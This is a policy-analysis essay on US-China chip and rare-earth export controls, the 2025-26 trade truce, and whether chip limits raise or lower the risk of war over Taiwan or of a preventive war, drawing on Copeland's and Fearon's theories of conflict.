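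## Does each restriction provoke the next one?

China limits exports too. It refines most of the world's supply of several metals that go into chips, cars and weapons, and since December 2024 it has repeatedly restricted what American buyers can get. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), a newspaper column, warns that the two countries are heading for an economic war that could turn into a military one.

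People often fear a spiral in which each restriction leads to a reply and each reply leads to a harsher restriction. That would require each country's limits to provoke the other's. The events of the past two years are stronger evidence that American limits provoke Chinese ones than the reverse.

| Date | Step | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 entities to its blacklist | Yearly tightening since 2022 |
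| 3 December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | The American package of the day before |
| April 2025 | China requires licenses to export seven rare earths | Trump's worldwide tariffs |
| 29 September 2025 | US extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | A loophole in the list |
| 9 October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls | Probably the change to the blacklist |
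| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a truce in Busan, South Korea | Economic pressure on both sides |
| July 2026 | US restricts some foreign-made robots | Worries about supply chains |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | Pressure in Washington over chips reaching China |
| 17 November 2026 | China threatens countermeasures | The remote-access rule |
| 24 November 2026 | China keeps its minerals ban on hold until 27 January 2027 | The end of the earlier suspension |
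| 25 November 2026 | US proposes a 20 percent tariff on most Chinese goods | A court ruling against earlier tariffs |
| 30 November 2026 | China requires licenses to export some advanced robots | Possibly the American robot restrictions |

### When Beijing hit back

China's reply of December 2024, a day after the American package, is the clearest case of one restriction provoking another. China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to any American buyer, and tightened checks on graphite. Beijing has since suspended only the wider ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), so the ban on exports to American military users remains.

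In April 2025, Beijing put seven rare earths under export controls after Trump announced tariffs on countries around the world, according to VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster. Beijing was responding to the tariffs, not to chip limits. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets inside electric motors.

The two countries came closest to a full spiral in October 2025. Washington extended its blacklist, Beijing widened its rare-earth controls ten days later, and Trump then threatened another 100 percent tariff. But three weeks later he met Xi in Busan and agreed to a truce instead. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), the Chinese controls helped pressure Washington to back down. So a harsh Chinese reply led to fewer restrictions, at least for a while.

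Under the truce, which also covers minerals, China suspended a 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees for American-linked ships, and sanctions on American companies, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), a German article for investors. China kept a 10 percent tariff.

### Why Washington's steps don't look like replies

On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). A week later, Washington issued the remote-access rule. China had just made a concession, so a new Chinese restriction can't explain the rule's timing.

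American politics explains the rule better. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China adviser to President Biden, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier over an affair with a businesswoman. American officials reportedly believe Chinese intelligence recruited her, a report China rejects. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments. Doshi served a rival administration and Chen was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, so both had reasons to make the White House look disorganized. But Treasury and Commerce had been arguing publicly about chip sales just before the rule came out, which supports their accounts.

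The tariff plan also has a separate origin. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The US Trade Representative opened investigations into excess factory capacity in March, and on 25 November proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including Japan and the European Union, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The basic rate for China is in line with what Beijing had already agreed to, but Washington said it could double the rate if talks collapsed.

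On 30 November, Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, hours after Beijing announced its robot controls. The warning wasn't a response to those controls either. It dealt with six Chinese decrees issued since April, and the three government departments that wrote it could hardly have done so in a few hours. Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards* noted that the warning also imposed no new restrictions.

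The United States has tightened its chip limits in most years, whether or not China has retaliated, though it has sometimes loosened them, as it did for the H200. The limits therefore look more like a continuing effort to close loopholes than one side of a spiral of retaliation. Either government can stop such a spiral by not responding, but Chinese restraint won't stop Washington from closing the next loophole.

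A security dilemma could still build up over many years, which a list of dated announcements wouldn't show. Each government can also prepare for a fight without starting one. According to the newspaper column, both are using the truce to gain the upper hand in the next round, and neither has offered the assurances that would make another round less likely.

### How far did Beijing hold back?

Beijing first responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November, when the Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to end on 27 November. Letting the suspension expire would have been an easy way to carry out the threat, because the ban would have returned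 without a new rule.

The extension lasts only two months, while the original suspension lasted a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. She also pointed out that China's general licensing requirements remain. Beijing has extended the truce without giving up the threat, and American companies can't plan more than a few weeks ahead.

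China was similarly restrained about the tariff plan. Its spokesman reserved the right to respond, but noted that Washington had exempted goods covered by a September deal in which each country agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. He asked Washington to put the deal into effect soon, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

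The robot controls of 30 November are a less clear case of one restriction provoking the next. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them tit-for-tat for the American restrictions of July. If so, China took over four months to respond, compared with one day in December 2024, and its response was fairly mild. Exporters need a license for legged robots that weigh at least 80 kilograms, run at 20 kilometers per hour or meet other such tests, but most finished two-legged robots are exempt, according to Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*.

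China might have introduced these controls anyway. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told The Straits Times that Beijing is systematically finding and controlling technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, so robotics was an obvious candidate.

Some of the new Chinese decrees could also make a future dispute more damaging. The United States warned companies that they could lose assets in China for complying with American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A company might then have to break either American or Chinese law. Beijing says its rules are defensive and don't target any country.

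China may still respond to the remote-access rule. The grace period for existing rentals runs until February 2027, so China could wait to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before responding.

### What have the restrictions cost?

Neither country clearly gained from Washington's sudden decision to require a license for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 for stock and orders it could no longer use, and American shareholders lost money. The restriction lasted only about three months, but Chinese companies went without new H20s during that time.

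The longer-lasting chip limits are harder to judge. A blocked sale deprives the seller of income and the buyer of computing power, but the United States may still come out ahead. Suppose an order would bring Nvidia $1 billion in profit, but the chips would help China build weapons that cost the Pentagon $2 billion to defend against. Blocking the order would leave the United States $1 billion better off. If China would only have used the chips to recommend videos, the United States would lose the full $1 billion. The limits clearly hurt China, but nobody has a reliable figure for the security benefit, so it is uncertain whether they leave the United States worse off.

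Mineral controls can do damage far beyond the value of the minerals. In May 2025 Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week because it didn't have enough rare-earth magnets. Suppose a $40,000 car needs $100 worth of magnets. Without them, the carmaker has to delay a $40,000 sale, while the Chinese supplier loses only a $100 one. This is why Beijing could put so much pressure on Washington at so little cost to its own exporters.

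The strength of that pressure depends on how soon buyers can find another supplier. According to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times, China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore that aluminum comes from, so replacing Chinese supplies requires extraction equipment at refineries elsewhere, not just a new mine. Adding that equipment takes time and may not pay if China later resumes cheap exports.

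American buyers may already be moving away from Chinese magnets. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of them from January to August 2026, but that only 9.6 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. Chinese licensing could explain part of the decline. Sky News Arabia reports that the US government also says Beijing hasn't kept its promise to make rare earths easier to buy. But a US rule gives American defense contractors another reason to buy elsewhere, because from January 2027 it will forbid them to buy magnets made or refined in China.

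Chinese mineral controls, like American chip limits, weaken the advantage they rely on. Each time Beijing cuts off a metal, it gives other countries a reason to refine their own, just as each American chip limit gives Huawei more customers. The new refineries and chip factories provide insurance against a future cutoff, but two countries that trusted each other would need fewer of them.

The proposed tariffs would add to the costs. For most Chinese goods, the 20 percent rate includes an existing tariff related to forced labor, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). For a product already subject to that tariff at 12.5 percent, the increase would be 7.5 points, or 27.5 points if talks failed and the rate rose to 40 percent. Tariffs from Trump's first term would apply in addition.

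Economists at Yale estimate that the whole plan would raise the average American tariff from 11.4 to 13.9 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). That is an extra $2.50 on every $100 of imports, counting all the economies in the plan, not only China. Because the US Treasury collects that money, the loss to the United States as a whole comes from trade that no longer happens and from companies that switch to more expensive suppliers. Christopher Gundermann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs would hurt American efforts to deal with excess capacity.

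The measures that the truce suspended are the clearest examples of mutual loss. Each government suspended some of its tariffs, fees or controls to get the other to do the same, which suggests that both would rather have neither set in place. The United States has not traded away its main chip limits in this way. It has sold exceptions to them, but it evidently believes that the limits' benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

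### Why has the truce held?

#### Mutual dependence

Each country could do the other serious economic harm, so both may be avoiding the steps most likely to provoke it. This deterrence explains the Busan truce well, since the two governments had just tried escalation. It also explains why Beijing kept the minerals ban on hold in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that new rare-earth controls would end the truce, according to NDTV.

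Deterrence didn't prevent the remote-access rule, though. Washington issued it three days before the Shenzhen summit, even though China could still cut off supplies. American officials may have guessed that Beijing would not risk the truce over rented chips, and so far it hasn't. Mutual dependence seems to prevent the most damaging steps while leaving room for many smaller ones. The Commerce Ministry counted more than 20 measures that the US Federal Communications Commission alone had taken against China since Busan, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

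American companies' interests in China help sustain the truce. In a 2026 survey that the ministry cited, 92 percent of the US-China Business Council's members said their Chinese operations were profitable. Companies that had failed in China or left were less likely to answer, so the figure probably overstates how profitable business there is. But it still shows that many American companies would lose from a new trade war.

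#### Chinese confidence in its own chips

Beijing may also care less about American chips than it used to. Trump and Xi hardly mentioned them in public in 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the results of the May and September summits as a Board of Trade, a longer truce and a promise to communicate better about AI risks, with no change to the chip limits. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's official summary mentioned chips. Beijing has also limited how many H200s its companies can buy, which suggests it does not want as many American chips as it can get.

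But public silence is poor evidence of what the leaders said in private. Xi told Trump that they should manage unresolved disagreements to keep conflicts from escalating, which Bloomberg took as a veiled reference to the new American measures. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry followed its first threat with another complaint about the remote-access rule. A government that no longer needed Nvidia's chips would have less reason to object. Beijing also has little reason for confidence yet, because Huawei is short of advanced memory.

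Confidence in Chinese chips may explain why Beijing offers little to get more Nvidia chips, but not why it held back after losing access to chips that China's leading developers still rent.

#### The leaders' own interests

Trump and Xi both benefit from appearing to get along. Xi greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, including in farming states, and he wanted Xi to buy more American crops.

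Trump's wish for a friendly summit seems to have influenced policy. According to American media reports cited by Head Topics, he put off tougher chip limits. On 16 November, when reporters asked about the divisions in his administration, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there." The Commerce Department still issued the remote-access rule that day.

Xi has a reason to stay on good terms with Trump anyway. Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" because other parts of the American government want stricter controls. If Beijing retaliated, it could strengthen those officials and lose the president's support. This would explain why China threatened countermeasures but kept its minerals ban on hold. Xi may not be giving up much. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump gained little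 from the year's three summits while Xi improved his position in the world.

Mutual dependence is the best explanation for the truce, because the same two leaders were in power when the 2025 trade war broke out. Their personal relationship better explains why Beijing was so patient in November. If the truce depends mainly on the economic damage each country could do to the other, it should survive a hostile Congress in 2027, but if it depends on the two men, a law that Trump could not easily block might end it.

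Congress could soon provide that test. NDTV reports that lawmakers are close to a deal to ban Chinese cars, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for strict chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Analysts quoted in Mint's *Trump and Xi’s show of friendship is good for markets* consider another extension of the truce plausible. Otherwise, the truce ends on 10 January. Hearings on the new tariffs begin on 25 January, and China's suspension of the minerals ban ends on 27 January.

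## Do chip limits make a war over Taiwan more or less likely?

The trade truce doesn't settle the dispute over Taiwan, which is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Washington sells Taiwan weapons but officially leaves open whether American forces would fight to defend it. In November 2026 Xi said that reunification had to happen. Within hours Taiwan detected about 30 Chinese military aircraft around the island, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the advanced AI chips that Washington is trying to keep from China.

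### How many of the world's chips come from Taiwan?

TSMC alone makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Taiwan's share was already 92 percent in 2019, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

Taiwan's share is smaller under wider definitions of the market. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports older TrendForce estimates that include every process of 16 nanometers or finer. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports a share of revenue among foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs.

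| What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|
| The most advanced chips | Over 90% (TSMC) |
| Factory capacity that uses extreme ultraviolet light | 80% (Taiwan, older estimate) |
| Factory capacity at 16 nanometers or finer | 68% (Taiwan, older estimate), falling to a forecast 60% in 2027 |
| Revenue of all foundries in 2025 | 69.9% (TSMC) |

The highest figure is the most relevant one for AI, and American factories haven't changed it much yet. TSMC made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025. But those wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Feith, a former White House technology official (Taipei Times (2026)), so a blockade of Taiwan would hold up chips from Arizona too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence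 from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

### Whom does the "silicon shield" deter?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from a Chinese attack. Asia Times traces the term to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. He argued that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of electronics, just as it drove Iraqi forces out of oil-rich Kuwait in 1991. In a newer version, China does not attack because its own economy needs the chips.

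Chip limits affect the two versions of the shield differently. If Beijing is deterred mainly by fear of a chip shortage at home, the limits weaken the shield, because Chinese companies have already lost access to many of the best chips. The limits may strengthen it if Beijing is deterred mainly by the American military, because Washington has more reason to defend Taiwan's factories if America's lead in AI depends on them.

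Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that any government would send troops to Taiwan just for chips. In an interview that NOWnews reported in October 2026, he said TSMC dislikes being called a shield because a shield is usually the first thing to get hit. He also raised the possibility that the United States would destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan during an invasion and rely on the ones in Arizona.

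### How the limits could raise the risk

Chip limits reduce the harm that a halt in Taiwanese production would do to China, but only for the chips China already can't buy. The limits cover only the most powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Phones, cars and factory machines need many other chips, so a war would still cause severe shortages in China. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, said in the Bloomberg podcast *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025) that China still got 70 to 75 percent of its semiconductors from abroad, mostly from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

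The limits also give Beijing a reason to want Taiwan's chip factories to stop production. The United States gets most of the world's new AI compute, so it has the most to lose. Chinese companies' own chips already provide about a third of China's compute, and that supply could continue during a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion would therefore hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI.

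Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China's opportunity is shrinking, because cutting off Taiwan's chip supply would do the most damage to American AI before new factories in the United States can replace Taiwan's. A Chinese leader who believed the United States was about to gain an unbeatable lead would have a reason to act before then.

However, American companies would keep the chips they already have if the supply of new ones stopped. Five of them own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, while there are about 1.8 million in China. Even if these five companies got no new chips, Huawei would need about 14 years to close that gap at its 2026 rate of production, or about three years if it doubled production every year. An attack on Taiwan would therefore be a poor way to stop an American breakthrough that was only months away.

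China might also use Taiwan to bargain. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Without invading, China could have its coast guard stop and inspect cargo ships leaving Taiwan until Washington relaxed its chip limits. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* judges that Xi prefers this sort of pressure to a great-power war.

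So far, though, Beijing has responded to chip limits with mineral controls, which helped bring about the 2025 truce without risking a naval battle. Military action in the Taiwan Strait may become more tempting to Beijing if American buyers find other suppliers of rare earths and the controls become less effective.

### How the limits could lower the risk

A chip shortage could make China's military less confident of winning. The military is adding AI to its drones, planning and simulated battles, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. But it would probably get first claim on China's chips, so a shortage may hurt Alibaba's customers more. Many weapons also work well with older chips that China can make itself.

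An invader would probably be unable to run TSMC's factories. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls the captured factories a "hollow prize". *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains that the most advanced production lines need Dutch lithography machines, which need German light sources and optics. The lines also need American design software and Japanese chemicals. TSMC and ASML have reportedly prepared a way to disable the lithography machines remotely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* adds that Taiwan's government or loyal workers might sabotage the factories.

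This is a strong argument against invading to capture the factories, but it doesn't apply to invading to deny them to the United States, because China would achieve that even if the factories were destroyed.

Pham and Scholten think the supply chain as a whole deters China better than TSMC does alone. No country can conquer the whole chip industry, because its suppliers are on three continents, whereas Russia could expect to keep the farmland and gas fields it conquered in Ukraine. China's chipmakers still depend on equipment from the United States and its allies, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so Beijing could still lose that supply by going to war.

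The two kinds of limits may therefore have opposite effects. Limits on chipmaking machines keep China dependent on imports for longer, while limits on chips push Chinese companies to manage without Taiwan. If the United States sold China finished chips but not the machines to make them, Chinese companies would keep relying on imports and a war would hurt them more. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, calls this a "jet-engine strategy" and asks whether the deterrence would be worth the cost to American companies and others. The United States currently restricts both chips and machines.

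Pham and Scholten accept that the restrictions buy time, but expect broad restrictions to make war more likely in the long run by pushing China to become self-sufficient. They want narrower limits with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal.

Whether Pham and Scholten are right depends on when a war is most likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of war is 1 percent a year without limits, and that the limits cut it to 0.8 percent for five years but then raise it to 1.2 percent because China has become self-sufficient. Over 20 years, the limits would raise the total risk from about 18 to 20 percent. If the danger passed after five years, they would cut the total from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. Pham and Scholten assume that the risk is spread over many years, and they acknowledge that someone who expects most of the danger soon might prefer to keep the limits.

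### Expected trade and present trade

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents wars. Liberals in international relations say that trade makes war more expensive. Realists reply that trade makes countries vulnerable, so they may fight to secure their supplies. Copeland's trade-expectations theory combines the two views, holding that a country has a reason to keep the peace when it expects good trade in the future but may fight before it grows weaker if it expects to lose that trade.

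Copeland illustrates this with a country whose economy produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. As it trades, the country specializes and comes to rely on imports, so if its partner later cuts it off, output falls to 85. The country therefore has 25 units at stake, the difference between 110 and 85.

If p is the chance that trade continues, the country can expect 110p + 85(1 − p), or 85 + 25p, units. That is 107.5 units when p is 90 percent and 90 units when p is 20 percent. If its leaders believe a war would leave the country with 95 units, they would prefer war when they put the chance of continued trade below 40 percent, even if trade were still flowing normally when they attacked.

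On this theory, the limits affect the risk of war more through Beijing's expectations of future trade than through the chips they block today. Approving H200 sales should raise those expectations, and the November rule on remote access should lower them. US policy has changed so often that Chinese leaders may not trust either signal.

On the Bloomberg podcast, Copeland himself supported continued restrictions on the most advanced technology, and he thought an attack on Taiwan very unlikely. He worries that a broad break in trade would convince Beijing it faced permanent decline. A government can follow his theory and still refuse to sell China Blackwell chips, as long as China can expect to keep trading in most other goods.

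Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and reports support for it in 86.7 percent of the cases. In a roundtable review of his book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Benjamin Fordham objected that Copeland examined only periods that ended in a crisis or war. That leaves out long periods of peace that trade may have helped preserve, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896. Fordham also found that Copeland covered some cases in only a few sentences, which makes the percentage hard to trust.

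Patrick Shea, another reviewer, pointed out that a country can recover from a cutoff. It can learn to make the missing goods, as China is trying to do with chips, and return from 85 units to 100. Copeland answered that the country's rivals may have grown to 120 or 130 in the meantime. His answer is more persuasive for AI than for most industries, because the world's supply of compute is growing so fast.

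### Is China in the same position as Japan in 1941?

Japan is the best-known example of a country that went to war after losing access to a vital import. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off its oil. Copeland estimates that the cutoff was weakening Japan by about 20 percent a year. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy, concluded in late November that President Roosevelt would not give way, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

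ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* compares the chip controls to the "ABCD circle" of America, Britain, China and the Dutch East Indies. The United States is again acting with allies, since the Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The podcast also discusses "temporal claustrophobia", a government's sense that it is running out of time. Japan's oil reserves shrank each month, and China could similarly fall further behind in compute each year.

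But the two situations also differ in important ways:

| | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it can't buy | Oil, which its navy and economy needed every day | The most advanced AI chips and the machines to make them |
| Could it take what it lacks by force? | Yes, from oil fields in what is now Indonesia | Probably not, because captured chip factories would stop working |
| Could it make a substitute? | Not enough synthetic oil | Yes, though its chips are weaker and scarcer |
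| Is it already fighting a major war? | Yes, in China since 1937 | No |
| Can it hurt the other side economically? | Only a little | Yes, by withholding rare earths |

The most important difference between the chip limits on China and the 1941 oil embargo on Japan is that a data center can keep running on its old chips, while a warship can't leave port without fuel. The oil embargo was also nearly complete, whereas Chinese companies have been able to buy some Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. And because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, a Chinese leader has more reason to fear a war than Japan's leaders had in 1941.

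Historians and political scientists also disagree about how far the embargo caused the Pacific war. Shea argued that Japan would probably have gone to war either way, since it would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union. Copeland agreed, and argued that the embargo explains why Japan attacked the United States instead. Fordham added that political assassinations in Japan had helped bring uncompromising men to power.

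If Copeland is right, an embargo can lead a government that already plans a war to turn against the countries that imposed it. Copeland's account is much weaker evidence that chip limits would push a government at peace to start a war.

The comparison would be more apt if Washington also cut off ordinary chips, spare parts and design software, and persuaded its allies to do the same. Factories across China's economy would then face shortages, and Beijing might think it had little left to lose by going to war.

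### What would a war cost?

On the Bloomberg podcast, Copeland cited a Bloomberg estimate that China's economy could shrink by 15 to 17 percent. He applied it once to a full break in trade and once to economic sanctions after an invasion of Taiwan. Either way, the estimate is for a loss of a large part of China's foreign trade, not just its chips. If its economy then grew 5 percent a year, China would need more than three years to recover.

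The chip limits hardly change what a war would cost China. Its economy produces around $20 trillion a year, so a 16 percent fall would cost it about $3 trillion. Even if China's major technology companies could have spent all their planned 2026 investment, about $102 billion, on chips from Taiwan, losing that supply would have added only about 3 percent to the cost of a war. Supporters of the limits can fairly say that a loss of around $3 trillion would still give Beijing a reason not to attack.

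The United States would lose heavily too. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites studies finding that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise American prices for logic chips, or processors, by more than 50 percent. Buyers would pay those prices for chips they could still find elsewhere, but there might be almost none of the most advanced AI chips to buy at any price. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicts that an invasion would delay the development of highly capable AI by years.

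Taiwan would suffer most, since semiconductors make up about 21 percent of its economy, according to Infobae. A short blockade would probably do less lasting damage than an invasion, because the factories could restart when it ended. After an invasion, they might need new machines, new suppliers and new engineers. None of these estimates includes deaths or the chance that the war would become nuclear.

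### How much do chips matter to Beijing?

The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since winning the civil war on the mainland in 1949, decades before TSMC, the island's main maker of advanced chips, was founded in 1987. The party has staked its legitimacy on eventually gaining control of the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make one of the strongest cases that chip limits raise the risk of war, but they too say that politics will remain the main factor.

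Some of the political pressures have little to do with AI. People in Taiwan increasingly reject unification, so Beijing has less hope of achieving it peacefully. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to attack. The party congress in late 2027 could be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States will hold presidential elections in 2028.

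Other pressures favor waiting. China has high youth unemployment and a troubled property market. Corruption scandals have raised doubts about its armed forces, which have little recent combat experience. Beijing may also think that American companies are exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, in which case denying those companies chips would be a weak reason for war.

Beijing also has to judge whether Taiwan could resist and whether the United States would help. *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Taiwan has improved its defenses, but that disputes between the president's party and the opposition-controlled legislature have made further progress uncertain. It also reports that Chinese propaganda uses American semiconductor policy to make people in Taiwan doubt that Washington would defend them. A Chinese leader who believed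 this propaganda would have a much stronger reason to attack than a shortage of Nvidia chips would provide.

The chip limits therefore probably have only a small effect on the risk of war, and it isn't clear whether they raise or lower it. They would matter most if Beijing were already close to attacking for political reasons and believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power. That combination is most dangerous while American AI still depends on Taiwan.

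Washington could reduce China's incentive to cut off the chip supply, without selling China more chips, by bringing chip packaging to Arizona sooner. But Pham and Scholten warn that the United States would be less willing to fight for Taiwan's factories if it no longer needed them. Beijing would gain less from an attack, but it would also have less reason to expect American forces to oppose one.

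## Could fear of falling behind provoke an attack?

Even without a dispute over Taiwan, either country could attack the other's AI projects to stop its rival from becoming stronger. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, or a preventive war if it leads to large-scale fighting. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers it the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. The possible targets he names include data centers, chip factories, power plants, AI models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins.

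### Why a rising country can't promise restraint

War is wasteful, so two governments should normally be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why they may fight anyway. A country that is growing stronger can promise to share what it gains, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong enough to take more. Its rival knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even if neither government hates the other or misjudges its strength.

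Suppose two countries dispute something that brings 1 unit of benefit a year. Both care a little less about the future than the present, so they value each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). The benefits together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. The winner of a war would get all of them, but each country would lose 1 unit by fighting. One of the countries is declining, and it has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today.

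If the declining country waits, the most its rival can offer now is all of this year's benefit, or 1. From next year, the rival will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining country could then expect from fighting. The value of waiting therefore depends on how far its chances fall:

| What the declining country does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 | 4 |
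| Waits, and its chance stays at 50% | 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) | At most 4.6 |
| Waits, and its chance falls to 20% | 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) | At most 1.9 |

The declining country does better by waiting if the balance of power holds, but better by fighting if it expects its chance of winning a war to fall below about 43 percent. Splitting the benefit evenly would give each country 5 out of 10, which is more than either gets from war. But once the declining country's chance of winning had fallen to 20 percent, it would accept a tenth of the benefit rather than fight, so its rival could stop honoring the even split.

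A nuclear war would change the result. If war did 20 in damage to each country, fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 20 = −15. The declining country would still get 1 if it accepted its rival's offer this year and gave up everything afterward. In this example, waiting is better whenever the damage to each country exceeds 4, however far the declining country expects to fall behind.

That conclusion assumes that the country loses only what is in dispute. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, considers whether China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. American writing gives Chinese leaders some reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use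 AI for "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Suppose in the example that China is certain its rival will dominate it next year, and that losing a war now would have the same result. If the war itself meant a loss of 20, attacking would make sense only if domination were worse than a loss of 40, twice the loss from the war. If domination were less than about 56 percent likely, attacking wouldn't make sense at all, because the war would bring a 50 percent chance of it. A government would therefore need to be very afraid of domination and fairly certain it was coming to start a nuclear-scale war.

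### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it to destroy some of the attacker's cities. Fearon, in his chapter in the collection, doubts that AI could remove this deterrent. AI would have to enable a country to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or to intercept almost all of them in flight.

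To destroy the weapons, an attacker would have to find submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and hit them all at about the same time. The plan would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together. If 100 hidden weapons each had a 99 percent chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived.

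An AI system might instead hack the communications that a government needs to order a nuclear launch. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers repaired the system. A country can also disconnect more of its nuclear systems from outside networks and use printed code tables that a hacker can't reach.

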